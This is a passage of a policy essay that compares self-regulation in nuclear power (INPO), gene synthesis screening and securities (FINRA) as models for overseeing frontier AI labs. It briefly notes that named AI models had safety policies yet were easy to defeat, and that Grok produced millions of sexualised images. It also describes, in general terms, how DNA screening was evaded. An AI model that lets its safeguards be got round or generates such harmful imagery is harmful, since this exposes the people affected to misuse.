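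The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in detail because it wanted something similar for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry, some for a single inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant.

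INPO grades each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot, and a plant that gets a 5 shuts down. About 40% of the grades were 1s, and 10 to 15% were 3s or 4s. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO keeps the grades from the public. This probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but outsiders can't check INPO's judgement. If INPO finds serious problems, it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had chosen to do this twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

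Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators were sleeping on duty, and the utility's top executives left the following year.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that one year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, compared with more than 90% in the three years before the article. Automatic emergency shutdowns, a better sign of safety than running time, also fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the 2000s.

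INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this. The NRC tightened its own rules after the accident, and companies that specialised in nuclear power later bought many of the plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and these purchases raised reactors' output by about 10%. INPO's inspections also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the NRC's. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. Every American utility with a reactor belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry.

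Cuts to NRC inspections may show how much the regulator matters. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with earlier ones, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It justified the cuts by the industry's better performance since 2000. NRC staff will also review the agency's agreement with INPO after an assessment due in December 2028. If plants perform worse while INPO's inspections stay the same, that would suggest the regulator mattered a great deal.

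AI labs would find INPO hard to copy. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* explains that oil companies are more numerous than nuclear utilities, use more varied technology and worry about protecting their methods. There are few frontier labs, but secrecy would be an obstacle for them too. For most of INPO's early history, each utility sold electricity in its own territory and lost nothing by letting another utility's engineers look around. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see research worth billions of dollars to OpenAI. Labs can avoid this by using evaluators who don't work for a competitor, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with METR, though such evaluators may know less about how a lab works day to day.

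### Gene synthesis: screening orders for DNA

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA are the closest parallel to AI labs, because a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another. Biologists who need a gene usually send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. Someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus the same way. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a home in London.

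Three years later, five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and have an expert examine any worrying match. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

The screening standard for DNA orders could easily have been weaker. In 2009 a group of mostly German gene-synthesis firms proposed a code under which a person would examine suspicious orders. Two larger companies, DNA2.0 and Geneart, preferred a cheaper, automatic check against a fixed list. Scientists and journalists criticised the cheaper plan, and the consortium that the two companies helped to found that year adopted human review. The race to the bottom stopped early, partly because outsiders could compare the two proposals.

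Coverage of 80% protects less than it seems to. Suppose that a buyer picks suppliers at random, with a 20% chance each time of reaching one that doesn't screen, and tries again after each refusal. The chance of finding such a supplier is 49% within three attempts and 89% within ten:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49 and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A buyer who knows which companies have not joined can go straight to one of them, but a careless or impulsive buyer may give up after the first refusal, as many chatbot users probably do.

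Members of the consortium can fail too. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple disguises. Thirty-six suppliers, including consortium members, sent the DNA. The buyers had ties to research, so a supplier that checked the customer as well as the sequence might have had some reason to ship, and a fragment is a long way from a working virus. But the test shows that membership is a poor guide to how well a company screens. The comparison with AI is quite close, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also came from companies with published safety policies and were easy to defeat.

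The industry has been better at fixing a shared weakness once someone finds it. In 2023, Microsoft researchers discovered that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They privately warned the software's makers and worked with them on a fix before publishing the results in October 2025. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins that were most likely to work. Suppliers had good reason to support the fix, since it cost them little and none of them wanted to sell the toxin.

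Sanctions are the weakest part of the scheme. The consortium can refuse or remove a member, but a company that leaves can keep selling DNA. Suppliers have not had a disaster that showed how much one firm's mistake would hurt the rest. Screening also costs money because experts have to review false alarms, and margins in the business are thin. A supplier that skips screening can deliver faster and more cheaply.

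Governments have been slow to require screening. In April 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, starting in spring 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required American suppliers to screen, though Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed one early that year. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. Britain has issued voluntary guidance.

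Compulsory screening would also have to cover machines that make DNA on the customer's own lab bench. They resemble open-weight models, because once a customer owns the machine, the supplier no longer sees what the customer makes. A manufacturer can build screening into the machine, but a skilled owner might remove it. So far these machines mostly make short strands, which a user has to join into longer ones, so regulators have some time.

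### Securities: FINRA and its predecessor

American stockbrokers can't avoid their industry's rules by staying out of the association that regulates it. A 1938 law let brokers regulate their own business through an association supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers filled this role until 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Membership was optional at first, and for some years the SEC itself regulated the firms that didn't join. Since 1983 the law has required nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join.

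FINRA inspects about 3,300 firms. It can fine them, expel them or bar individuals from the business, and it has recently barred roughly 200 people a year. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record on a free website. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

A scandal on the Nasdaq stock market in the 1990s showed why the supervisor is needed. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers hardly ever used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at the customers' expense. The dealers' association was supposed to police the market but had failed to act on signs of trouble. In 1996 the SEC censured it and made it promise to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five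 years. The association's members had not exposed the problem, and Christie and Schultz, as outsiders, could find it only because the price data were available.

The best evidence on discipline comes from Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, who examined the records of all financial advisers, most of them brokers, registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found new ones in the industry within a year, so only about 28% of offenders were out of the industry a year later.

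Firms that hire brokers with records of misconduct tend to have more misconduct among their existing staff. Offenders thus move to the laxest firms, even though every firm belongs to FINRA and follows the same written rules. Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson found that many brokers with serious misconduct on their records leave FINRA's reach and keep advising customers under other regulators, for example as insurance agents.

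FINRA has tried to put particular pressure on its weakest members. Since 2022 it has been able to make a firm with an unusually bad record set aside money that the firm can use only with FINRA's permission. An AI standards body could similarly run more frequent tests on the labs with the worst results, or require those labs to carry insurance against the harm their models do.

The SEC also tried a voluntary scheme, with much worse results. The Deepwater Horizon commission recounts that in 2004 the agency let large investment banks that joined the scheme assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and others failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices. In 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the scheme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The comparison with brokers is rough because banks do different business, but the SEC had much less control where firms could choose whether to take part.

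Strong sanctions also bring legal problems. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges doubted that a private body could put a company out of business without government involvement. The AI labs' planned version of FINRA would not have that power.

### Which conditions went with success

| | Responsible Care | INPO | DNA suppliers | FINRA |
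| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did one firm's failure hurt the others? | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Yes, partly through shared insurance | Probably, but no disaster has tested it | Somewhat, through investors' trust |
| Could members see what others did? | Very little | Yes, through inspections and shared grades | Very little | Yes, through FINRA's inspections and public records |
| Could anyone punish a member? | In theory, by expulsion | Yes, including the insurer and the NRC | Only by removing it from the consortium | Yes, with fines and bans |
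| Who stayed outside? | Most firms, mainly smaller ones | No utility with a reactor | About a fifth of capacity | Few brokers, but many other advisers |
| What happened? | Fewer accidents, no clear fall in pollution | Much better performance | Most orders screened, but easy to deceive | Many offenders punished, many rehired |

INPO and FINRA, the two schemes backed by government agencies, could inspect members and act against the bad ones. The chemical companies and the DNA suppliers relied mostly on goodwill. This fits King's explanation in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have a threat from outside the industry, an impartial way to judge compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. King and Lenox had earlier suggested that "informed outsiders" should punish violators, because competitors may go easy on one another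 or use penalties to hurt a rival.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three problems with self-regulation programs. The first is adverse selection, in which the worst firms join to hide among better ones. The chemical industry's program, Responsible Care, did attract dirtier companies. The second is moral hazard, in which firms make less effort once membership protects them. This may be why Responsible Care's members polluted more than similar plants outside it. The third is free riding, in which firms benefit from a program without joining, as other chemical companies did when Responsible Care's members improved the industry's reputation. Compulsory membership prevents most free riding but does little about the other two problems unless someone also checks what members do.

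Frontier labs currently have less reason to police one another than nuclear utilities had. When Grok produced millions of sexualised images, regulators pursued X and SpaceXAI, and the stricter labs did not have to pay. A law that made labs share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as Price-Anderson does for reactors, would give each lab a strong reason to monitor the least careful. The law would also have to cover the makers of open-weight models, or the labs that are already the most careful would end up paying for the least careful.

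Four cases can't prove a rule, particularly when they are well known partly because they succeeded or failed so clearly. INPO had few members, shared insurance, little competition and a powerful regulator all in its favour, so its record can't show which of these it could have done without. The outcomes aren't comparable either, since a reactor's emergency shutdowns and a broker's misconduct measure very different things. In three of the four industries, the rules govern employees or companies with a licence, a plant or a reputation to lose. Only the DNA suppliers, like the AI labs, mainly have to stop strangers from misusing what they sell, and their scheme has the least evidence about whether it works.
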